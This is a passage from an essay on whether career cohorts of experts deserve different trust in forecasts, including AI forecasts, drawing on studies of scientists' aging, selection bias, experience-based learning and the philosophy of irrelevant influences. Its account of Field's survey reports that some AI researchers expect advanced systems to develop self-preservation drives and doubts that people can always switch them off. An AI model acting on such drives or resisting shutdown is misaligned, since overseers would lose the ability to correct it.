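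After a star scientist died, papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the total rose by roughly 5%, an increase too small to distinguish clearly from zero. The extra papers were cited unusually often. The number of non-collaborators' papers among the most-cited 1% of medical research rose by about 38%, while the number in the least-cited quarter barely changed.

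Azoulay and colleagues had expected the star's competitors to take over, but the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. These newcomers were not necessarily young, and the change came from established scientists moving in from elsewhere rather than from a new generation replacing the old one.

This pattern fits gatekeeping better than it fits stars stubbornly believing in their own ideas. I mean gatekeeping in the loose sense that a powerful person's presence keeps others out. The newcomers brought recent work from other fields and mostly didn't build on the star's papers, so they already had different ideas before the star died. The death changed where they thought it was worth working. Papers by non-collaborators also rose more when the star was more eminent, by about 13% where the star was above the median for citations and by about 4% where the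 star was below it.

Stars rarely blocked outsiders directly, since only three of the 452 had sat on a government funding panel in their last five years and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders didn't want to challenge a star. After a star's death, former collaborators may also have kept newcomers out. Fewer outsiders entered when those collaborators held positions of influence, although these comparisons are noisy.

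The deaths of older stars had only a small effect on their subfields, and most of the overall effect came from stars who died younger. If scientists became more stubborn with age and this held their fields back, the deaths of the oldest should have had the largest effect. Perhaps the oldest had already lost some of their influence, but in that case age was making them less able to hold their fields back.

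The newcomers added new approaches to the dead star's subfield without displacing the existing ones. They didn't publish more in total, because the papers they wrote there replaced papers they would otherwise have written elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues think their findings lend some support to Planck's claim, but they decline to say whether science as a whole gains.

The difference between gatekeeping and stubborn belief matters for forecasts. Gatekeeping distorts what people work on and publish, but a scientist who stays out of a field to avoid a fight still has an opinion about it, which an anonymous survey can record. So even if senior figures in AI held back rival research programs, that would be a reason to distrust the published literature more than a poll. It would be little evidence of how good the senior figures' own probabilities were.

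### Do scientists' ideas age with them?

Most scientists are not stars and leave no record of when they accepted a theory, but they do leave reference lists. Cui, Wu and Evans, in *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*, studied about 1.1 million researchers with careers of at least twenty years and found that the average age of the work they cited rose from 8 to 12 years over a 40-year career. The paper a scientist cited most had typically come out just before their own first publication. The age of cited work rose faster among scientists who had early success. Scientists who worked with younger colleagues, changed institutions or took up new topics tended to cite newer work.

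*Nintil* describes a similar pattern in a study of medical papers, in which 22% of researchers at the start of their careers cited new ideas, compared with 15% of those forty years in. *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008) reports that among professors over about 41, older ones cite older literature. That study compared professors of different ages over a few years, so on its own it can't separate an age effect from a cohort effect. Cui and colleagues followed the same people through their careers, which makes the two effects easier to separate.

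James Evans, one of the three, doesn't think this is only because the brain slows down. In the University of Chicago's *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, he compares well-known scholars to aging musicians whose fans only want to hear the hits, since other people push the scholars back toward the work that made their names.

Cui and colleagues also found that veterans disproportionately criticize younger scientists' papers, but their measure of criticism is shaky. They used a language model to sort citations and counted every citation that compared or contrasted two pieces of work as criticism. A senior researcher who reports that a new result differs from a younger colleague's would count as criticizing the colleague's work.

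A later version of this research appeared in the journal *Science* in May 2026. According to Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news service, it covered 12.5 million scientists and found that their work becomes less disruptive and more novel as they age. Here, a "disruptive" paper is one that later authors cite without citing the older work behind it, and a "novel" paper combines older work in new ways. Older scientists also pushed junior colleagues toward older references, as heads of laboratories and as reviewers.

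The disruption measure has drawn heavy criticism. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, set out how it works. Take a paper and count the later papers that cite it alone (*i*), those that cite it along with its references (*j*), and those that cite only its references (*k*). Then

disruption = (*i* − *j*) / (*i* + *j* + *k*)

Two papers of the first kind and one of the second give a score of 1/3, so a paper that almost nobody noticed can count as disruptive. Larrègue and Gingras found that Iraq and Nigeria ranked highest in the *Science* paper's own country data, with 57.5% and 56% of their papers scoring above zero. China's share was 26.9%, although its scientists were at almost exactly the same average career stage. Iraq is unlikely to lead the world in breakthroughs, so the index is probably measuring something else, perhaps a habit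 of citing local work.

The *Science* paper also used the end of mandatory retirement at American universities in 1994 as something close to a natural experiment on turnover. Cui and colleagues argued that the change made American scientists cite older work than British ones. Larrègue and Gingras point out that the difference in reference age was statistically significant in only two years, 1998 and 1999, and amounted to about 0.3 years. When they extended the series to 2024, they found that references had been getting older in both countries since well before 1994, with no visible break when the law changed. The average reference age for 1995 to 2024 was 10 years in the United States and 9.9 in the United Kingdom. This evidence doesn't show that keeping older professors in their jobs slowed the spread of new ideas.

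In Asia Business Daily's *Why Do Older Scientists Become More Conservative?*, the biomedical engineer Park Jonghwa suggests that disruptive people may leave academia earlier, so that the veterans who remain are the cautious ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because the decline also appeared among 64,385 scientists who all had careers of at least forty years, though people who last that long may not be typical.

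The decline isn't uniform either. *The Longevity of Innovation* (Lin, Risha and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly 87,419 long-serving scientists moved into new fields as they published more papers. Disruptiveness fell with career age in every group, but the quarter who moved into new fields fastest were about as disruptive late in their careers as the slowest quarter had been at the start of theirs. The paper relies on the same contested index, so the size of the effect means little, but the general finding matches the one about reference lists, that what people have done since they trained matters as well as how long ago they trained.

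The reference lists are much better evidence than the disruption scores. They make it fairly likely that scientists keep drawing on what they learned early, but they don't show whether this makes their judgment worse. A researcher who cites older work may not have kept up with the field, or may remember why an idea failed the last time somebody tried it.

### The ideas that failed

The historical cases have a more basic flaw as a guide to who is right today. Historians and sociologists mostly chose them because the new idea won. Darwin was right about evolution, Lavoisier about combustion, and the supporters of plate tectonics about moving continents, so early supporters look wise and holdouts look stubborn. A fair test would also count new ideas that attracted young scientists and then failed.

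Suppose there were 100 disputes in which younger scientists favored a new idea more than older ones did, and the idea was right in 20 of them. Historians cover 10 of the 20 successes but only 2 of the 80 failures, because failed ideas soon look like curiosities. Someone reading the history would find 12 disputes, with the young on the right side in 10, so their success rate would appear to be 83% when it was actually 20%.

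The general rule is easiest to state in odds, meaning the number of successes for each failure:

apparent odds = true odds × (chance that a winner gets studied / chance that a failure gets studied)

In the example, the true odds of success are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Winners have a 50% chance of being studied and failures 2.5%, so winners are 20 times as likely to be studied, and the apparent odds are 0.25 × 20, or 5 to 1. The table gives the apparent success rate for other values.

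| True success rate | Winners 5 times as likely to be studied | Winners 20 times as likely to be studied |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 69% |
| 20% | 56% | 83% |
| 50% | 83% | 95% |

Nobody knows the real ratio. But even the milder one more than doubles a success rate of 20%.

Studying only the ideas that won also hides why younger scientists accepted them. They might be better at spotting good ideas, or they might just be more open to new ideas, good or bad. Either way, they will look better whenever the new idea wins. Suppose the young accept 60% of all new ideas and the old accept 30%, and neither group can tell a good idea from a bad one. If 20 out of 100 new ideas are right, the young accept 12 of those and the old accept 6. A study of only those 20 would make the young look like better judges, even though they also accept 48 of the 80 wrong ideas and the old accept only 24.

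| | Times the young were right | Times the old were right |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ideas that won | 12 | 6 |
| 80 ideas that failed | 32 | 56 |
| All 100 ideas | 44 | 62 |

Younger scientists were right twice as often about the ideas that won. Older scientists were right more often across all the ideas, but only because most new ideas in this example are wrong and older scientists reject new ideas more often. If more than half of new ideas were right, younger scientists would do better, and that wouldn't reflect skill either.

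There is very little evidence on whether young scientists are more likely than older ones to accept new ideas that later prove wrong. The clearest test concerns polywater, a supposed new form of water that excited chemists in the late 1960s and turned out to be ordinary water with impurities. According to *Nintil*, Diamond found in a 1988 study that young scientists were no more likely to believe in it than older ones. This is weak evidence that young scientists don't accept ideas just because they are new.

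Younger people have sometimes favored ideas that turned out badly. Of the cases *Nintil* reports from Sulloway's collection, psychoanalysis drew the strongest preference from the young. Many of Freud's specific claims have since fared badly, although some of his broader ideas, such as the importance of unconscious mental processes, survive in other forms. In the debate over spontaneous generation, older scientists were slightly more likely to favor the correct position, but the difference was too small to mean much. Outside science, young fund managers bought more heavily into technology stocks than older ones did before the 2000 crash.

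Put next to the winners, these cases don't form much of a pattern.

| New idea | Who favored it? | What became of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lavoisier's chemistry | The middle-aged came first | Won |
| Darwin's theory | The young, by a modest margin | Won |
| Psychoanalysis | The young, strongly | Many specific claims abandoned |
| Plate tectonics | The old came first | Won |
| Polywater | Neither | Failed |

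Five cases are far too few to estimate a success rate, and only one of them is a plain failure. A forecaster would need to know whether a gap in support between young and old scientists is more common for right ideas than for wrong ones. Suppose a new idea has a 20% chance of being right before anyone looks at who supports it. If the young favor half of the right ideas and half of the wrong ones more strongly than the old do, finding such a gap leaves the chance at 20%. If the gap appears for half of the right ideas but only a quarter of the wrong ones, finding it doubles the odds from 0.25 to 0.5, which raises the chance to 33%. The polywater case weakly suggests the second situation, and the psychoanalysis case the first. Neither situation would justify raising the chance from 20% to anything like 80%.

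Even a complete list of which ideas won and lost would be an awkward guide to AI forecasts, because most forecasts come with a date. A young researcher who predicted in 1995 that neural networks would take over machine learning by 2005 would have been right about the idea but wrong about the date. Researchers had discussed neural networks for decades before 2012, but the mainstream of the field regarded deep ones as impractical, so anyone drawing up the list in 2005 might well have counted them as failures. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, the best-known people who turned out to be right about them, were already veterans by then.

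## Why might cohorts reach different forecasts?

The history of science is a poor guide to which cohort to believe, but knowing why their forecasts differ may help. There is reason to listen to young experts if their forecasts are higher because they use the latest systems every day, but not if they are higher because only enthusiasts entered the field. Planck's principle doesn't help because it doesn't specify why the cohorts differ.

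The main possible causes are that cohorts have learned from different periods, know different things now, differ in who entered and stayed in the field, and have different career stakes. These causes can shift forecasts in opposite directions, which may be one reason the gaps measured among AI researchers are small.

### Learning from the years of a career

People tend to give more weight to events they lived through than to events they only read about. Economists call this experience-based learning, and they model it as a weighted average of past years. Someone with *n* years in a field gives the *j*-th year of their career a weight of

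*j*^λ / (1^λ + 2^λ + … + *n*^λ)

The number λ (lambda) controls how much less older years count than recent ones. If λ = 0, every year counts the same, and if λ = 1, the tenth year counts ten times as much as the first. Years before the career get no weight, which is a simplification, because people do read history.

Suppose AI progress was slow from 1985 to 2011 and fast from 2012 to 2025. An expert who started in 1985 has 41 years of experience, of which the last 14 were fast. With λ = 0 the fast years get 14/41, or 34%, of the weight. With λ = 1 they get

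(28 + 29 + … + 41) / (1 + 2 + … + 41) = 483 / 861 = 56%

An expert who started in 2012 has seen only fast years, so they get 100% whatever λ is.

| Started in | Weight on the fast years, λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 34% | 56% | 71% |
| 1998 | 50% | 74% | 87% |
| 2012 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Experience-based learning could explain much of the 30-point gap in the invented example, where the younger group says 40% and the older group says 10%, but it can't explain all of it for the expert from 1985. Suppose both groups agree that participation has a 40% chance of falling below 55% if AI progress stays fast, and no chance if progress slows again. With λ = 1, this expert's forecast is 0.56 × 40%, or about 22%. Even with λ = 0, it is about 14%, which is still above the older group's 10%.

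The model also implies that the gap won't last. Suppose λ = 1 and progress is slow from 2026 to 2030. The weight on the fast years falls from 100% to 55% for the expert who started in 2012, but only from 56% to 45% for the one who started in 1985, so the gap shrinks from 44 points to about 11. Someone who started in 2026 has seen only slow years and becomes the most skeptical. Under experience-based learning, newcomers change their forecasts the most after a surprise, whether progress is faster or slower than expected, while under a permanent cohort effect nobody's forecast would change.

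### Evidence from investors and consumers

The best tests of this model come from finance and inflation. In *Depression Babies*, the economists Malmendier and Nagel compared how American households invested between 1964 and 2007 with the returns on stocks and bonds since the head of the household was born. People who had lived through better stock returns were more likely to own stocks and invested a larger share of their money in them.

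Malmendier and Nagel estimate that the 2008 crash made up about 6.7% of a 30-year-old's experience in 2009, and that its share will fall to 3.8% when that person is 40 and 1.7% at 60. The formula with λ = 1 gives almost the same figures (6.7%, 3.7% and 1.6%). Malmendier and Nagel calculated that the crash should lower stock ownership by about 6 points among 30-year-olds and about 3 points among 60-year-olds.

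Studying experience directly also avoids the problem that age, period and cohort are tied together by a fixed sum. The returns a person has lived through don't change linearly with age or year, so the researchers could control for both at once.

Past stock returns affected stock ownership but not bond ownership, and past bond returns did the reverse. If AI forecasts work the same way, a career spent watching AI improve would affect forecasts of AI capabilities, while a career spent watching labor statistics would affect forecasts of labor force participation. Two cohorts could then disagree on one question and agree on another.

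In *Learning from Inflation Experiences*, Malmendier and Nagel (2012) used a University of Michigan survey that has asked American households about future inflation since 1953. Around 1980, people under 40 expected inflation over the next year to be almost 3 percentage points higher than people over 60 did. The younger group had mostly experienced the inflation of the 1970s, while the older group had also lived through decades of low inflation. The gap faded slowly over the many years of moderate inflation that followed.

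To isolate the effect of experience, the researchers removed anything that moved everyone's expectations in the same quarter, such as the news or professional forecasts. A link between personal experience and expectations remained, which would not have happened if everybody had learned from the same history in the same way. When two people's weighted experience of inflation differed by 1 percentage point, their forecasts for the next year differed by about 0.7 points. For inflation five to ten years ahead, the difference was about 1.2 points. The stronger link at the longer horizon may matter for AI, where many disputed forecasts reach decades ahead, although consumer prices are a very different subject.

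The estimates also show which columns of the table are realistic. *Exposure, Experience, and Expertise* (Malmendier 2021), a review of this research, gives figures that correspond to a λ of about 2 for next year's inflation and between 1.1 and 1.9 for stocks. The 2012 estimates for inflation five to ten years ahead imply about 0.8. Recent years therefore count for more than early ones, but early ones still matter. Applying these values to AI experts is guesswork, and the studies count experience from birth instead of from the start of a career.

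### Experts are not immune

Consumers may rely on their own experience because they know little else about inflation. That reason doesn't apply to members of the Federal Open Market Committee, the Federal Reserve group that sets US interest rates, because their staff gathers the data, runs the models and gives them all the same forecast.

Malmendier describes a study of these policymakers that she conducted with Nagel and Yan. The researchers used the inflation each member had lived through to calculate the forecast that experience-based learning would predict, and compared it with the member's own forecast. They measured both as differences from the staff forecast. Between 1992 and 2007, personal experience explained about 35% of the variation in how far members' forecasts departed from the staff's.

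Members who had lived through more inflation also gave speeches that leaned more toward high interest rates. In votes from 1951 to 2014, a typical difference in inflation experience between members raised the chance of a dissent in favor of tighter policy by about a third and lowered the chance of a dissent in favor of looser policy by about as much. But members dissented only 2% to 4% of the time, so each change was roughly one percentage point.

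Other researchers had found that when committee members departed from the staff forecast, they usually made it less accurate. Malmendier concludes that personal history led members to forecast worse than they would have by copying their staff. The argument is plausible but indirect, since it combines one finding about accuracy with another about experience. Whether a cause like this should discredit a belief depends on more than its effect on accuracy in one committee.

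The committee's history also shows that birth year is a crude measure of experience. Henry Wallich, a governor from 1975 to 1986, was born in Berlin in 1914 and lived through the German hyperinflation of 1923. He dissented 27 times, still the record, mostly because he was determined to fight inflation. An American born in the same year would have grown up without hyperinflation. Similarly, of two AI researchers who started in 1985, one may have spent the next decade in a laboratory that made steady progress and the other in a company that collapsed.

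Professional investors show a similar pattern. Greenwood and Nagel studied the young fund managers who favored technology stocks before the 2000 crash. Malmendier and Nagel report that these managers were also more optimistic than older ones about stocks in general. A manager who had started in 1991 had seen little except rising prices. The finding fits experience-based learning well, but young managers may also have favored technology stocks because they knew more about the internet than their older colleagues.

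### Different knowledge

Cohorts may disagree because they have different evidence today. People who build with the latest AI systems every day see abilities that haven't yet shown up in published tests, as well as failures that don't appear in demonstrations. If younger experts do more of this work, their forecasts contain information that older experts' forecasts lack.

Veterans may have the advantage on other questions, such as how quickly AI will change the economy. In the 1970s and again from the late 1980s, AI went through "winters", when interest and funding collapsed after researchers had promised too much. An expert who started in 1985 saw a commercial boom in expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, end within a few years. That person may know in detail why customers gave up on a technology that had looked impressive in tests. Such memories are mainly evidence about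 how long a capability takes to affect the economy, whereas experts who use new systems every day learn mainly what those systems can do.

Knowledge can be passed on more easily than experience. A veteran can spend a month using the newest systems, and a newcomer can read a history of expert systems. If cohorts' forecasts differ because they know different things, the gap should shrink once each cohort learns what the other knows. If the forecasts differ because of experience, much of the gap should remain, just as differences remained among policymakers who all had the same staff forecast.

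Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, surveyed 111 researchers, engineers and graduate students to study what AI experts know and how it relates to their views on catastrophic risk. P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. About 10% of the people contacted took part. Respondents rated their familiarity with eight technical terms and their agreement with nine statements about AI.

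Respondents' answers formed two clusters. The first group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off and that others overstate the risks. The second group saw AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop drives toward self-preservation. This group also knew more of the vocabulary of AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had either never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on.

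Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight" well (it means methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of everyone else. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

The survey only modestly supports that reading. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it explains about 5% of the variation. Causation could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety.

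The roughly ten safety researchers in the sample, most of them from the fellowship program that funded the survey, may also account for part of the pattern. Roughly 26 respondents knew "scalable oversight" well, and about four of those thought people could always turn AI off. If all ten safety researchers were among the 26 and none of them agreed, then four of the other 16 did, or 25%, and the gap with the rest of the sample falls from 26 points to 16. With only 16 people, a gap of that size could easily be chance.

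Field also ran an experiment, which is better evidence about causes. Respondents read one of four randomly assigned passages. Three warned about the dangers of technology, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. The passages' effect on opinions was small and not statistically significant. This counts somewhat against the idea that missing knowledge causes the disagreement. But the passages took less than five minutes to read, and longer reading might have more effect. The sample was also small, since only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 per passage.

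None of this shows that the knowledge gap follows cohort, because Field asked about years of experience but didn't compare the views of newcomers and veterans. Field also found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. Each side therefore lacked some of the other's knowledge, and testing only one kind of knowledge would have given a misleading picture of who the experts were.

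### Who enters and who leaves

Cohorts can differ even if nobody learns anything, because people choose their fields. Suppose half of all students would give the event in the invented example a 50% chance and the other half would give it 10%. The average student says 30%. If the optimists are three times as likely to go into AI, the new cohort is three-quarters optimists, and its average is

0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 10% = 40%

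Nobody's opinion has changed, and the cohort knows nothing that the average student doesn't.

It isn't obvious which cohorts selection into the field would make more optimistic. Recent publicity about human-level AI could attract believers, but high salaries could attract people who have no strong opinion about it. AI winters offered little money or prestige, so the people who joined then may have been the most committed, which could make veterans more optimistic than newcomers.

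Departures can also change a cohort's average forecast. If 100 people with the same even split start together and half of the doubters later leave, the average among the remaining 75 is about 37%, which is 7 points higher than before, although nobody changed their mind.

A group's forecasts can improve when its weaker forecasters leave. Benchimol, El-Shagi and Saadon (2020), in *Do Expert Experience and Characteristics Affect Inflation Forecasts?*, followed professional forecasters of US inflation from 1997 to 2017. Those who forecast badly were more likely to drop out of the survey, so the forecasters who had been there longest were partly selected for skill. Boldness, meaning how far someone's forecast was from everyone else's, had no significant effect on who stayed.

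A field can filter out poor forecasters only if feedback comes quickly. Official inflation figures come out every month, so a forecaster who is usually wrong soon has a record that shows it. Long-range forecasts about AI can't be checked that quickly. People leave AI for other reasons, such as money, failed projects or loss of interest, so veterans in AI are much less likely than veteran inflation forecasters to have lasted because they forecast well.

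### Career stakes

People may not forecast what they believe, and young people often have more to lose from an unusual prediction. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts of company profits. Among equally accurate analysts, the inexperienced were also more likely to lose their jobs over bold forecasts that departed from the consensus. This gives young analysts a reason to herd, or stay close to what everyone else predicts. *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting* (Clement and Tse, 2005) likewise found that analysts with more experience or a better record were more likely to make bold forecasts.

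A simple model shows what herding would do to a survey. Benchimol and colleagues note that a forecaster may want to avoid both being wrong and standing out. Suppose the forecaster picks a report that minimizes

(report − belief)² + *k* × (report − consensus)²

where *k* measures the cost of standing out. The best report is then

(belief + *k* × consensus) / (1 + *k*)

Suppose the consensus is 20%, and *k*, the weight forecasters give the consensus relative to their own belief, is 1 for juniors and 0.25 for seniors. A junior who believes 40% reports 30%, and one who believes 10% reports 15%. Seniors with the same beliefs report 36% and 12%. Herding pulls juniors' forecasts toward the consensus from both sides, so it narrows their spread more reliably than it shifts their average. It can hide a gap between cohorts if juniors with high forecasts move toward a lower consensus set by their seniors,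 or exaggerate one if juniors at AI companies follow an optimistic consensus at work.

Employers can also reward forecasts that lean in a particular direction. In *Analyzing the Analysts*, Hong and Kubik found that, among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than the consensus had better careers. Optimism mattered more, and accuracy less, for analysts covering companies whose shares their employer was selling, and during the stock market mania of the time. An AI company that is raising money has a similar interest in optimism about AI, but the resulting pressure applies to senior staff at least as much as to junior staff.

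Seniority can also change forecasters' incentives. In *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, Lamont (2002) analyzed two decades of year-end forecasts in *Business Week* and found that economic forecasters made more extreme and less accurate forecasts as they became older and more established. According to The University of Chicago Magazine, Lamont's explanation is that forecasters earn their pay by building a reputation, and accuracy is secondary. An established forecaster can recover from a wrong forecast, and one striking prediction that comes true attracts many clients.

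This result may depend on the survey, though. Stark (1997), in *Macroeconomic forecasts and microeconomic forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, repeated the test on forecasts collected by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia and got results that contradicted Lamont's. Stark thinks a difference in method between the two surveys can explain both sets of results. The relevant difference may be anonymity, since the Philadelphia survey doesn't reveal who made which forecast and forecasters therefore can't gain publicity from an extreme prediction.

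If career stakes affect the forecasts people give, the same people should give different forecasts anonymously than under their own names. What researchers say about AI in a newspaper under their own names is weak evidence of what they believe, whether it is a professor's bold claim or a junior researcher's cautious one.

### Telling the causes apart

Several of these causes could operate at once, and a single survey can't separate most of them. For each cause, the table lists an observation that would point to it and how that cause would affect the weight a forecast deserves.

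| Cause | Observation that would reveal it | More weight, less or no change? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from the years lived through | After the same surprise, newcomers revise more than veterans, whether the news is good or bad for AI | No change between cohorts, but less for each extra person with the same experience |
| Hands-on use of recent systems | Heavy users agree across cohorts, and the gap shrinks when others get the same practice | More for heavy users of any age |
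| Memory of failed booms | The gap shrinks when newcomers study why earlier booms failed | More for people with that knowledge, mainly on dates and economic effects |
| Believers enter the field | Newcomers already differ from similar students in other fields on the day they start | Less for agreement within the cohort |
| Doubters leave the field | People who left had lower forecasts than those who stayed, but were just as accurate | Less for agreement among veterans |
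| Poor forecasters leave the field | People who left had worse records than those who stayed | More for veterans |
| Career stakes | The same people give different forecasts when they are anonymous | Less for signed forecasts, no change for anonymous ones |

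## Does it count against a forecast that it depends on when the forecaster was trained?

Suppose an economist who finished a doctorate in 2018 thinks there is a 40% chance that participation will fall below 55%. The economist then learns that a very similar colleague who finished in 1988 says 10%, and realizes that anyone with the colleague's career would probably say the same. Should that make the economist less sure of the 40%?

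Philosophers call a cause of belief like the forecaster's year of training an irrelevant influence. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) defines one as a factor that influenced someone's belief but doesn't bear on whether the belief is true. Everyone's beliefs have such causes, so they can't all count against a belief. It is hard to say which ones should worry a forecaster or someone who relies on the forecast.

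### Cohen's choice between Oxford and Harvard

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen could do graduate work at either Oxford or Harvard. Cohen thought the two equally good and chose Oxford because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. The two departments disagreed about the analytic/synthetic distinction, which separates sentences that are true because of what their words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried") from sentences that are true because of how the world is ("some bachelors are tall"). Peter Strawson defended the distinction at Oxford, and Willard Van Orman Quine attacked it at Harvard. Students at both places knew the same arguments but mostly came to agree with their teachers. Cohen read articles on both sides and decided that Quine was wrong, but later realized that a Harvard education would probably have led to the opposite conclusion.

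Cohen generalized the worry in *Paradoxes of Conviction*, a lecture published in a book in 2000. The lecture starts with identical twins who grow up apart, one as a Presbyterian and the other as a Catholic. When they meet, each has already heard the other's arguments and learned how to answer them. Each also sees that she would hold the other's faith if she had had the other's childhood.

Applied to the economist from 2018, the skeptical argument goes like this:

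1. If I had trained in another period, I would have looked at much the same evidence and given a different forecast.
2. So the evidence doesn't explain why I say 40% and my colleague says 10%. Our training does.
3. My training is no reason to think that 40% is right, and I can't justifiably believe that my grounds are better than my colleague's.
4. It isn't rational to prefer a view to its rival without better grounds for it.
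5. So I should be less confident in 40%.

Cohen wasn't sure that the argument was sound, but couldn't find the mistake either. One of Cohen's own examples shows that a belief's dependence on upbringing isn't enough to undermine it. People who grew up believing that the earth is round might have believed it was flat if they had grown up among flat-earthers, but that needn't bother them, because they can show that their grounds are better. The argument must therefore depend on step 3, the claim that neither side's grounds are better.

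The cohort version is also weaker at step 1, because career cohorts in AI have partly different evidence, whereas Cohen and the Harvard students had read the same articles. In a reply to Elga, whose view comes up below, the philosopher Joshua Schechter defines an irrelevant factor more narrowly than Vavova does, as one that bears neither on the truth of a belief nor on the person's possession of evidence for it. The year someone trained affects what evidence they have, so it may not be irrelevant by Schechter's definition.

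White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives an example of a belief whose cause also justifies it. White remembers that a friend's new baby is named Owen, and so believes that the baby is a boy. Similarly, a veteran's memory of customers abandoning expert systems can both explain and justify doubt that AI will change the economy quickly. A forecast's dependence on when the forecaster was trained is a worry only for the disagreement that remains once the cohorts have shared what they know.

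### When does a cause give reason to expect error?

One reply to Cohen is that the causes of a belief never matter. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that if the evidence supports a belief, people can count it as luck that their upbringing inclined them toward it. Boot, in *Paradoxes of Conviction*, an essay that shares Cohen's title, argues that Cohen confuses what first produced a belief with what sustains it now. Cohen acquired the belief at Oxford, but his later study of Quine's arguments sustained it. Reflection can also overturn what people learn early, as when David Hume gave up the Presbyterianism of his childhood.

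Boot is right that reflection has some value. But at both Oxford and Harvard, reflection mostly confirmed the local view, which suggests that it was biased toward that view. Boot concedes that upbringing partly shapes how people reflect as well as what they start out believing.

Dworkin's reply proves too much, as Vavova points out. Someone who learns that a hypnotist made them believe that Portland is the capital of Maine should start to doubt it, although the hypnotist is no evidence about Maine. (The capital is Augusta.)

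In Vavova's main example, you watch a video, read data on pet therapy for sick elderly people, and become convinced that it works. Then the experimenters tell you that hidden images in the video primed half of the participants to misread the data, but they can't tell you which half you were in. You can't reasonably argue that because pet therapy works and you believe it does, you must have been in the unprimed half. Suppose people reach the right conclusion 90% of the time without priming and 50% of the time with it. Before you look at the data again, your chance of being right is the average, 70%.

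The experimenters know that someone could have primed them too, but they have no particular reason to think anyone did. Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken, meaning a reason that doesn't rest on the disputed belief or on the arguments for it. A stricter rule would require people to revise unless they have independent reason to think they are *not* mistaken. Vavova rejects this rule because nobody can vouch for all of their own faculties without using some of them, so it leads to skepticism about nearly everything.

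Under the milder rule, Cohen should probably worry. He thought the schools were equally good, yet one of them was giving its students a false belief, and nothing independent of the dispute showed that it was Harvard. He would not need to worry if, for example, Harvard students had copied Quine because he was charismatic, while the Oxford teachers lacked the charisma to have that effect.

White doubts that irrelevant influences on a belief give any reason to question it beyond what ordinary disagreement gives. If Harvard had no graduate students, but Cohen knew that any it admitted would reject the analytic-synthetic distinction, which he accepts, White grants that Cohen should still worry. He attributes that worry to what informed people would conclude if they were there. Vavova answers that a worry can arise without disagreement. If a dictator had brainwashed everybody, nobody would dissent,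 but anyone who found out would still have reason to doubt their beliefs.

A forecast's dependence on when the forecaster was trained seems to count against it in some cases but not others. Telling a forecaster "You would say 10% if you had trained in 1988" adds little to the fact that people who trained in 1988 say 10%. The remark becomes a separate reason for doubt when it comes with an explanation of what went wrong in someone's training.

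| What a forecaster learns | Does it give independent reason to expect error? |
|---|---|
| People who trained earlier give lower forecasts | It reports a disagreement, so somebody's forecast is probably off, but it doesn't identify whose |
| With earlier training, I would have given a lower forecast | It mostly repeats the same disagreement |
| Most of my cohort took its view from one admired laboratory head without checking it | Yes |
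| My forecast ignores the years before my career, although I think those years matter | Yes, and it shows which way to correct |

"Less confident" is also a strange instruction for someone whose forecast is a probability. If the economist moves from 40% toward 50%, they now think the fall in participation is more likely, and if the colleague moves from 10% toward 50%, they get closer to the economist's 40%. Vavova accepts that the right revision could be up, down or none at all, depending on how the influence worked. Yarandi, in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, describes "gray cases", in which learning about an influence is worrying and gives a reason to investigate further, but doesn't justify giving up the belief. Many experts who find that their forecast matches their cohort's are probably in this position.

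### Breaking one's own standards

*Lucky to be rational* (Elga 2008) gives a sharper test with two versions of the Oxford case. In one, both universities teach the same standards for judging arguments, and students at both violate them by trusting local experts too much. A scholar who learns this should become less confident. The same is true of a pilot who calculates that there is enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then notices that the plane is so high that lack of oxygen can ruin a pilot's reasoning while the pilot feels fine. The pilot should doubt the answer even if it is correct.

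In the other version, the universities teach different basic standards and the students apply them perfectly. Elga thinks this scholar needn't become less confident. Knowing that a coin toss or a whim decided your standards is unsettling, but the unease comes from a general worry that anybody's standards might be wrong. Elga argues that knowing about the toss makes this worry more vivid without making it stronger.

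Learning from the years of one's own career can resemble the pilot's problem. In the simple model of experience-based learning, an expert who started in 2012 gives no weight to the slow years before then, and this doesn't feel like a mistake. If that expert agrees, when asked, that the earlier record should count for something, the forecast violates the expert's own standards. Elga's test gives no reason to change the forecast of an expert who studied the earlier record and concluded that deep learning made it obsolete. The test also applies to veterans, who may never have asked how relevant their early disappointments still are to today's systems.

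Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, defends permissivism, the view that the same evidence sometimes allows more than one rational response. For example, paleontologists can disagree about what killed the dinosaurs without any of them being irrational. Schoenfield considers two rules for people who learn what caused their beliefs. One tells them to lose confidence if there is a significant chance that the belief is irrational, and the other if there is a significant chance that it is false. Under both rules, they estimate that chance without relying on their reasoning about the question.

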